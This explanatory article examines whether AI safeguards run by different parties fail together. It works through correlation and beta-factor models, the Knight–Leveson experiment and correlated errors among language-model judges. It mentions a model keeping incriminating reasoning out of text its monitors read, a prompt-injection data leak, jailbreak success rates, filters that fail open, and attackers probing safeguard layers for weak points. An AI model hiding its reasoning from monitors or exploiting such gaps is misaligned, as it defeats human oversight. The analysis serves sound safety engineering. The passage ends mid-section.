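# Whether AI safeguards run by different actors fail independently or together

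## Who runs AI safeguards and what independent failure means

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. It can be technical, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack, or institutional, such as an audit or a legal duty. Several organisations usually run safeguards around the same model. The developer trains the model and teaches it to refuse certain requests. The deployer, which puts the model into a product or uses it in its own operations, limits what the product can do. A cloud provider often hosts the model on its computers and watches for abuse. Users can follow or break the rules for using the model. Regulators can take a model off the market, and auditors inspect the companies' controls.

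Engineers speak of defence in depth when a system has several safeguards and harm requires all of them to fail. AI companies have adopted the term. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses it in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) for a set of protections that the company considers imperfect individually but very hard to defeat together. If two safeguards each miss one harmful case in ten, the pair might miss only one in a hundred. But that figure assumes that the second safeguard is as likely to catch the cases the first missed as any others. Two safeguards that come from one supplier, or that tend to miss the same cases, may protect little better together than either does alone.

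### The five parties

Developers run the safeguards closest to the model. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, to decline dangerous requests. It also added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read an exchange as it happens and block the answer when the request or the output looks like a harmful cybersecurity task. Anthropic counts its offline monitoring of past use and its restrictions on access as two further layers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes a monitor for misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its instructions or outside its authorised scope. The monitor covers all external use in which the model operates tools. Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor did, which strengthens one layer, but OpenAI also found it less likely to put incriminating reasoning into the text that monitors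 read, which weakens another.

A developer can cut off a customer as well as block an answer. OpenAI sorts requests to its earlier model GPT-5 by risk, emails a warning to an organisation that repeatedly exceeds a threshold, and ends that organisation's access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. On its own service, a developer sees the requests, the answers and the model's written reasoning. It usually knows much less about the product built around the model, such as which databases the product connects to or who is using it.

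The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides deployers' work between the team that builds an application and the organisation that puts it into service. The team checks the model's inputs, filters its outputs and controls user access. The organisation classifies its data, decides which data the application may access and prepares for incidents. The framework assigns these duties, but firms do not necessarily carry them out. As an example of what one firm does in practice, the insurer MAPFRE says in a statement published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that it blocks unauthorised topics and anonymises personal data. A deployer can withhold a database from a chatbot or switch the chatbot off, but it normally cannot retrain the model and relies on the developer to tell it about the model's weaknesses.

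Cloud providers see traffic from many deployers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out the rules for Bedrock, which gives AWS customers access to models from several developers. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, checks them automatically, and may have people review what a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only flagged traffic. Some customers qualify for zero retention, and for them this safeguard is absent or much weaker. AWS can also block images that appear to show child sexual abuse, and can suspend a customer's access to a model or to all of Bedrock. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, relies more on filtering during the exchange. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that check the prompt and the answer, grade them on four levels of severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and return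 an error or withhold the answer. Microsoft also monitors separately for customers whose behaviour suggests abuse.

Users have the weakest tools. CoSAI asks them to follow acceptable-use policies, limit the data they enter and report anomalies, and acknowledges that they rely on developers and providers for security controls. Microsoft also advises organisations to teach staff to recognise deceptive AI-generated text, voices and videos. Often only the user can see that an answer makes no sense for the task, and they can prevent harm by not acting on it. In deliberate misuse, though, the user is the attacker, so this layer provides no protection.

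Regulators can stop all use of a model, but they do not control individual requests. Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, the models' developer, many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Regulators rely on what companies give them and what others report.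 Auditors are even further removed from individual requests. They examine controls for certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which CoSAI lists among the duties of cloud platforms, but certification does not itself block misuse. Each party's legal obligations vary by country.

The episode is a small piece of evidence that separate parties catch different problems. Amazon sells access to Claude models and shares an interest in their success, yet its researchers found a gap that the developer's testing before release had missed.

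### Safeguards that one party supplies to another

Counting five parties overstates the number of separate safeguards, because the parties buy from each other. Cloud companies divide the work with their customers based on what the customer buys, an arrangement called shared responsibility. With software as a service, the provider supplies a finished application, such as Microsoft's Copilot, and runs most of its protections. With platform as a service, the customer builds an application on a model that the provider hosts. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents computers and secures nearly everything that runs on them. AWS holds Bedrock customers responsible for what they and their end users enter, and for the output.

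Microsoft divides the tasks into three layers, the AI platform, the application and its usage, and calls for a safety system in both the platform and the application. It recommends that organisations start with ready-made software because this requires the least expertise. That is sensible advice for a firm without security staff, but it leaves one supplier running more of the layers.

The platform and the application can even use the same safety product. For customers who build their own application, Microsoft suggests Azure AI Content Safety as one way to supply the application's safety system. Microsoft also applies that product's filters by default, at the platform level, to models that customers reach through one common kind of hosting, with the threshold for text set at medium severity. A deployer that followed the advice could count two safety systems while running the same classifiers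 twice on the same text.

AWS sells a comparable filter, Guardrails, which MAPFRE uses. AWS notes that deployers can place it in front of models that AWS does not host, including those of OpenAI and Google. This can make safeguards more independent, because an OpenAI model behind an AWS filter combines the work of two companies. But using one filter for all of a deployer's models can make safeguards less independent, because every product then has the same weak point.

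According to Microsoft's documentation, if the Azure filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still goes through unfiltered. The reply carries the usual success code, and only an error message inside it shows that no filter ran. Microsoft advises deployers to check for that message. One outage could therefore remove the filter from many deployers' products at once, and deployers who don't check for the message would not notice.

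CoSAI describes a case in which four parties had a chance to prevent the harm. An attacker uses prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text a model reads, to make a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. The model's developer is responsible for its susceptibility and for documenting it. The cloud provider is responsible for isolating each customer's processes, which limits the spread of the damage. The application's builders should have validated the input and kept the chatbot away from the data, and the deploying organisation should have classified the data properly and had a response ready. CoSAI makes exactly one party accountable for each component, which helps after an incident, when each company would otherwise blame the next. But assigning accountability does not establish how likely the four are to fail on the same attack.

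### Independent failure and correlation

Suppose a developer's classifier and a deployer's filter are both meant to stop the same set of harmful cases. The classifier misses a case with probability p1, and the filter misses it with probability p2. Their failures are independent if a miss by the classifier does not change the probability of a miss by the filter. The probability that a case passes both is then p1·p2, so if each safeguard misses 10% of cases, that probability is 1%.

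When failures are not independent, the general formula is:

P(both) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the misses. The formula can be derived by scoring each case 1 if a safeguard misses it and 0 if it catches it. This score has variance p(1−p). The covariance of the two safeguards' scores is P(both) − p1·p2, and their correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of their variances. Solving for P(both) gives the formula.

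When both miss rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.3 then adds 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027 to the independent figure of 0.01, so 3.7% of harmful cases pass both safeguards. If the safeguards always fail together, ρ is 1 and 10% of harmful cases pass, the same as if the deployer had installed no filter. Once the classifier has missed a case, the probability that the filter also misses it is 10% under independence, 37% at a correlation of 0.3, and 100% at a correlation of 1.

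A correlation is hard to interpret without the miss rates. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of cases and the filter 10%. The highest correlation they can have is about 0.30, and at that value every case the classifier misses also gets past the filter. If the two safeguards had equal miss rates, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that their misses only partly overlap. Correlation can also be negative. If two safeguards each miss 10% of cases but never the same ones, their correlation is about −0.11 and nothing gets past both.

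Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that anyone can show two safeguards are independent. In their field, the engineering of safety-critical computer systems, designers have long hoped to multiply small failure rates, so that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this argument "simplistic" and see no feasible way to validate the independence it needs. The obstacle is the amount of testing. Even if two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful cases, independence predicts only one joint miss in 10,000, so a tester would need about 100,000 harmful cases to see ten joint misses.

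Finding evidence against independence is much easier, as Bloomfield and Rushby also acknowledge. If two safeguards each miss 10% of 1,000 harmful cases, both should miss the same case about 10 times if they fail independently, and about 37 times if their failures have a correlation of 0.3. That gap is far too wide to be explained by chance. Testers can also measure the combined failure rate directly. Anthropic reports that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time when its first generation of classifiers was added. The 4.4% already reflects any correlation between the model's failures and the classifiers'. It applies to the attacks in that test, and a new style of attack could change both figures.

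### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have dealt with the same problem in hardware for half a century. A reactor may have two cooling pumps so that it can survive the loss of one, but a flood or a maintenance error can disable both. The beta-factor model handles this with a single extra number. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures has a common cause which disables all the components together, and that the rest strike each component separately. For two components that each fail with probability p, the chance of losing both is approximately:

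P(both) ≈ β·p + ((1−β)·p)²

With p at 1% and β at 10%, common causes contribute 0.1% to the probability that both safeguards fail. Separate failures that coincide contribute 0.9% squared, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, compared with 0.01% if the safeguards failed independently. The 10% is illustrative, not a measurement of any AI safeguard.

| Each safeguard fails | Both fail if independent | Both fail with β = 10% | Share due to common causes |
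|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.8% | 55% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 99% |

The chance that two safeguards fail together by coincidence falls with the square of p, the failure rate of each, while the chance that a common cause defeats both falls only in proportion to p. Common causes therefore account for a larger share of joint failures as the individual safeguards improve. Adding safeguards exposed to the same common causes helps little. A third with the same failure rate would lower the chance that all of them fail only from 0.108% to 0.100%, which hardly justifies adding it. Halving β, the share of each safeguard's failures that come from common causes, would nearly halve that chance.

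In the 1% row, β = 10% is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1 in the earlier formula, so even a correlation this small can multiply the joint failure rate by ten.

The model crudely assumes that every common cause disables all the safeguards. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, note that risk studies of commercial nuclear plants now mostly use the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models. These assign separate probabilities to events that disable two, three or all of the components in a group. They would suit AI safeguards better, since an outage of one cloud filter leaves the developer's refusal training intact, but they need more data on past failures.

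### Common cause, cascade and shared difficulty

Two safeguards can fail on the same case by three routes, and the chatbot that leaks personal data can illustrate each.

A common cause is a single fault, supplier, assumption or incentive that makes several safeguards fail. If the application's builders and the cloud platform both rely on one filtering service, an outage of that service removes both filters. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same pattern in self-driving cars. In some designs, a second system checks that driving decisions are safe, but it uses the same map of surrounding objects as the main system. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the map omits that person, and the checker approves a path that would hit them.

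In a cascade, one safeguard's failure causes the next to fail. Suppose the deploying organisation wrongly labels its customer records as public. The access control relies on that label, so it lets the chatbot read the records. The access control is working as designed, and an engineer who tested it alone would pass it.

Safeguards built separately, with no link between them, can still miss the same cases because some cases are hard for every safeguard. An injected instruction that reads like routine correspondence may look harmless to the model and to another company's filter, for the same reason it would look harmless to a person. Programs that separate teams wrote in the 1980s showed this effect by failing on the same inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby consider shared difficulty a chief reason to disbelieve claims of independence. They point to an accident with a driverless Cruise taxi and ask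 whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. They add that such cases do not seem to become rarer as testing continues.

The three routes to joint failure need different remedies. Buying the filters from two suppliers removes a common cause but doesn't fix the mislabelled records, which need an access control that inspects the data instead of relying on the label. Changing supplier helps with shared difficulty only if the new safeguard uses different information, such as the customer's payment history instead of the text of the request. A measured correlation combines all three routes, so an investigator has to reconstruct particular incidents to separate them.

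### Missed harms and false alarms

Besides missing harm, a safeguard can fail by blocking legitimate requests. Layers whose errors are less correlated catch more harm, but they also block more legitimate requests, because a request must pass every layer. If a classifier and a filter each wrongly block 10% of legitimate requests, together they block 19% if their errors are independent, 16.3% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and 10% if they always err together.

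Developers make this trade deliberately. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, a practice it calls a safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts routine coding more often. The margin can also be reduced. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that diverts about 85% fewer biology queries to a weaker model.

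A high blocking rate alone is weak evidence that a safeguard works, because a filter that blocked everything would miss no harms. False alarms can also cause safeguards to fail together. If customers complain about false alarms at every layer, they press every company to loosen its settings, and the safeguards are then likely to miss the same borderline cases.

### What a correlated layer still adds

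A safeguard is usually worth having even if its failures are correlated with another's. At a correlation of 0.3, the filter in the earlier example still stops nearly two thirds of what the classifier misses. Bloomfield and Rushby make a related point about nuclear plants. An ordinary control system runs the reactor, a limitation system intervenes if conditions drift, and a highly assured shutdown system backs up both. Nobody relies on the limitation system to guarantee safety, but it almost certainly reduces how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown.

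A layer can help against an attacker even if it eventually fails. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, notes that it may delay the attacker, force the attacker to use more resources, and alert the defender to the attack. To see the effect of alerts, suppose an attacker keeps trying until one attempt succeeds or the provider closes the account, and each blocked attempt has a 10% chance of leading to closure. With one safeguard that misses 10% of attempts, the attacker has about a 53% chance of succeeding before closure. Adding the correlated filter, so that 3.7% of attempts pass, reduces that chance to 28%. If the two safeguards failed independently, it would be 9%.

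That calculation treats every attempt as independent, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. OscarD warns that an intelligent adversary can probe each layer for its weakest point, and that a sufficiently capable one may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. In OscarD's example, no number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs would keep out a state's hackers, and one very strong layer would work better. An attacker who finds a prompt that defeats both the classifier and the filter can keep using it, so the average miss rate no longer describes the risk.

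Warnings also have to reach someone who can act on them. AWS does not give model developers the exchanges it retains on Bedrock. A series of blocked attempts can therefore be obvious in AWS's records, but the developer, who could retrain the classifier, has no access to them. If AWS wants an explanation from the customer, it emails the address on the account.

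## The Knight–Leveson experiment: separate teams, shared errors

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions run on the same inputs, and a voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority's answer. With three versions, a mistake in one does no harm if the other two are right on that input. The technique dates from the late 1970s and borrows from hardware engineering, where a spare component takes over when another wears out. Copies of one program would all contain the same bugs, so redundancy in software requires versions that different people wrote.

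If three versions of a program each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, the majority is wrong on only about three inputs in a million. This kind of arithmetic led some engineers to propose testing each version less thoroughly, and even buying versions by mail order from hobbyists, as Knight and Leveson mention in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Transport systems already relied on pairs of programs. The Airbus A310's flap control disconnected itself if its two programs disagreed by more than a set amount, and Swedish State Railways turned signals red around Gothenburg when its two programs differed.

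N-version programming stayed mostly within safety-critical industries because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with the technique again.

### The test of independence

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, had 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each write a Pascal program from the same specification. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work and answered their questions by email. They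 had corrected the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it, so it was an unlikely source of shared errors.

Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such an event happened every ten minutes, one million inputs would cover about 20 years of use.

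Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1%, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

Yet on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together. Exactly two failed on 551 of these inputs, three on 343 and four on 242. On the remaining 119, between five and eight versions failed. To see what independence would predict, Knight and Leveson took each version's measured failure rate pᵢ and calculated the probability that more than one version fails on an input:

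P(more than one) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Here P₀ is the probability that no version fails, the product of the terms (1−pᵢ), and P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. If the versions failed independently, the measured failure rates would produce about 126 joint failures over a million inputs, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number was ten times as high, 100.51 standard deviations above the prediction. A gap of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

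Programs written at universities 3,000 miles apart failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them too. Version 20 failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall, so chance alone would produce less than one shared failure on average.

In the published counts, when one randomly chosen version failed, another failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.07% on an average input. This dependence corresponds to a β of about 2% in the beta-factor model, where β is the fraction of failures assigned to common causes. Even a β this small matters, because the versions failed so rarely that coincidence alone would have produced almost no joint failures.

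Voting still greatly reduced failures, from about 700 inputs in a million for the average single version to about 40 for the majority vote, averaged over all possible groups of three versions. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that critics of design diversity often cite the rejection of independence but omit this improvement. They also warn that the improvement is an average, and that some groups of three did considerably worse than some single versions.

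### The errors the programmers shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more versions. The faults unique to one version were often familiar slips. One programmer forgot to assign a value on one path through a function, which caused 607 failures. Another fault, using the wrong array index, caused 1,297.

The shared faults were subtler and came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounded cosines gave a different answer. Another task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This omission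 made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Some parts of the task may have been harder than others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Compilers and tests may also catch the mistakes that only one person makes, so that the remaining faults are mostly misconceptions that several people share. Testing would then improve each version while making the remaining failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off mathematically.

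### The criticisms and the 1990 reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment had not used the technique properly. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". The critics also objected to the 200 acceptance tests, the short specification and the small programs. They said that a more disciplined process at UCLA had produced only one pair of identical faults among the 82 that the programmers removed before acceptance.

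In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson argued that independence concerns whether programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA papers reported faults without testing for joint failures. The same input can trigger two faults that look unrelated, even when they are in different parts of the two programs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson examined the faults of the 27 versions in detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990).

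The charge of poor quality was also weak. The average version in one of the UCLA experiments failed on 27% of its inputs, compared with 0.07% for the students' programs, although the UCLA inputs may have been deliberately difficult. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. Knight and Leveson left those choices open, which gave their programmers more room to differ.

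The best evidence against the critics came from a separate experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs for NASA, using a method close to UCLA's, and a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA ran them on 921,000 inputs. The group, which included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

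Other objections are stronger. Students wrote the programs, which were only a few hundred lines long, so the numbers may not apply to large commercial systems. Knight and Leveson accept this, but add that a participant with more than ten years of professional experience shared failures with a student who had none. Joseph also complained that they counted a vote as failed whenever most versions were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed and the voter could have detected the disagreement. Whether that matters depends on the system. A railway can turn its signals red when programs disagree, but an aircraft that is landing cannot stop. An AI filter that only allows or blocks requests can miss a harmful one only by allowing it, so two filters that both miss it will always agree.

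### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically that one should expect dependence. They considered all the programs that competent teams might write for a task. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is. A program picked at random then fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs.

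Now pick two programs separately. On a particular input x, neither team's result affects the other's, so both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The term E[θ]² is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so two programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never met.

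In Eckhardt and Lee's analogy, two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The conditions are equally likely, and the same one always applies to both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 26%, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. Neither coin influences the other, but one tail is a sign that the condition favours tails, just as one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard.

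In a more extreme case, θ is 0.5 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each program fails on 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of inputs, and two fail together on 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5%. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only 0.25%, so joint failures are ten times as common as independence predicts. The variance of θ accounts for 2.25 of the 2.5 percentage points. If one program has failed, the input must belong to the hard tenth, so the other fails half the time.

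Adding programs helps in this example only if a single correct program is enough. With three programs, all of them fail on 1.25% of inputs, and each further program halves that figure. Majority voting does not help. On a hard input each program is as likely to be wrong as right, so the majority is wrong half the time whether there are three programs or 21. If θ on those inputs were 0.6, adding programs would make the majority wrong more often.

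The formula also fits the Knight–Leveson data. Two randomly chosen versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. The square of the average failure rate accounts for only 0.5 of those, and the variation in difficulty accounts for the other 12.5.

For a new system, nobody knows θ, because measuring it would require many separately written versions. So Eckhardt and Lee had to assume values when they calculated how many programs a very reliable system would need. With an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, five voting programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently. Under the variation in difficulty they considered plausible, it would take 17 programs.

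### Different methods

The result assumes that both teams draw from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. Their teams use different methods, which could mean different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θA and θB. On a given input, both programs fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over inputs gives:

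P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the programs from method A fail half the time on one tenth of inputs, as before, and those from method B fail half the time on another tenth. Each program is wrong on 5% of inputs, but at least one of the two is right on every input. The covariance is −0.25%, which exactly cancels the 0.25% that independence predicts. If the two sets of hard inputs partly coincide, the result lies in between:

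| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5% | 10 times as often |
| Half | 1.25% | 5 times as often |
| One tenth | 0.25% | Equally often |
| None | 0% | Never |

Hiring separate teams is therefore not enough to make their programs fail independently. It prevents one team from copying another's mistakes, but the same inputs remain hard for both. Giving one team a method with different weaknesses can do more to reduce shared failures, even if the resulting programs are no more reliable on their own. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extended the mathematics from programs to other kinds of redundant system, and researchers have since studied whether language models and AI safeguards fail independently.

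It is hard in practice to find two methods with opposite weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller found a positive covariance in the Knight–Leveson data. They found a negative covariance in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. They conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between two versions and cannot assume it is favourable.

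A different method may also be worse. In the example above, if B's programs failed on more than half of A's hard inputs, the mixed pair would do worse than two programs from method A, however well B's programs did on other inputs.

Keeping teams apart can also make it harder to catch mistakes in the requirements, which affect every version. Airbus used different programs side by side in its A320, but Boeing decided against this for the 777 because separating the teams would have limited conversations between software engineers and system engineers. Boeing relied on those conversations to catch such mistakes.

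### Combining antivirus products

Antivirus products resemble AI safeguards more closely than missile software does, because competing companies build them to detect harmful material and one alarm can be enough to block a file. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (2009), Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues collected 1,599 malicious programs from decoy computers on the internet between February and August 2008. They submitted each program daily for up to 30 days to VirusTotal, which ran it through 32 antivirus engines. The test covered only each product's signature detection, which compares files with patterns from known malware.

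Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, used these data to calculate how every possible combination of engines would have performed. They first discarded the six worst engines, which missed more than 10% of submissions, to avoid exaggerating the benefit of combining products. None of the other 26 caught everything on its own. Of the 325 possible pairs, 80 (about 25%) missed nothing, as did 52% of the groups of three and every group of 15.

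On average, pairs of engines still did not fail independently. A fuller analysis, *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), puts the average pair's miss rate at around a tenth of the average single engine's. The failure rates published for the 26 engines imply that they missed at most about 4.4% of submissions on average, so independent pairs would have cut the miss rate at least twentyfold. Pairs drawn from the best engines achieved more than a hundredfold improvement.

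Shared difficulty explains at least part of the shortfall. The hardest sample got past 21 of the 32 engines at least once. The ten best engines caught most samples easily, but they still missed the hardest ones more than half the time, so replacing a mediocre engine with a good one made little difference for those samples.

The engines also differed in when they failed. Companies wrote signatures for new malware at different speeds, and a user with several products was exposed only until the fastest company responded. Some engines stopped detecting malware they had caught earlier. Gashi and colleagues show two engines that each missed the same sample on several days, but both missed it on only one of those days.

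The numbers are less certain for two reasons. Many of the samples were variants of one another. The 1,054 that appeared only once fell into just 81 families, so the engines were tested on far fewer distinct threats than the total number of samples. VirusTotal also sent all the antivirus companies samples that many engines had missed. This raised detection rates, but it also gave competitors a common source of information, which may have made their products more alike.

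How a user combines the alarms matters as much as which products they buy. If one alarm is enough to block a file, 52% of groups of three products catch everything, but only 4.6% do if two of the three must agree. Requiring agreement should reduce false alarms, but Bishop and colleagues could not measure by how much because their data included no harmless files.

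## Language models from different developers: how often they make the same mistakes

Many AI safeguards are themselves language models. Companies use one model to grade another's answers, filter training text for new models, and watch deployed models for misbehaviour. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out that this practice assumes the checking model errs on different cases from the model it checks, and that people almost never test this assumption. If both models accept the same false statement, the check will not flag it.

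A checker bought from another developer can still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Eckhardt and Lee's result applies here too: separate teams' systems still fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Language models may also share causes of error that the student programmers in Virginia and California mostly lacked, such as learning from much of the same text.

### The same wrong answers

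*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. It used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. The average pair matched 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. Models that picked among the wrong answers at random would match a third of the time on HELM and 13% of the time on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options.

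Random picking is a weak baseline, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting. Two students working independently would also match more than a third of the time when both were wrong. But tempting answers probably don't explain the most extreme pairs. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, so a customer who bought both would have got very little variety. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

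In a regression, two Hugging Face models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture matched 7.6 points more often. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. Accuracy had a stronger effect when both models were accurate. So the best models from competing companies, which a careful buyer would be most likely to pair, tend to make the same mistakes.

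These figures describe only cases where both models are wrong, and don't measure how often that happens. When two filters that can only allow or block a request are both wrong about it, their errors always match, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong.

### Models as judges of other models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so high agreement alone does not make them alike. CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies:

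CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. Models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing. The calculation uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so the score also reflects how confident the models are.

The team then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of that correlation is legitimate, because a good judge resembles other accurate models, which deserve high scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller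 Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models' answers, and found a simple mechanism for this kind of error. The judge model marks a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from its own developer. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers as wrong on questions it got wrong.

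Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Pairs of better models can still let fewer errors through, because each model errs less often. For example, if two models each err on 20% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both err on 7.2% of cases. If a better pair has error rates of 5% and a correlation of 0.5, both err on only 2.6%. However, a second model used as a checker would miss 53% of the first model's errors in the better pair, compared with 36% in the weaker pair.

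Adding more judges does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation:

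Effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

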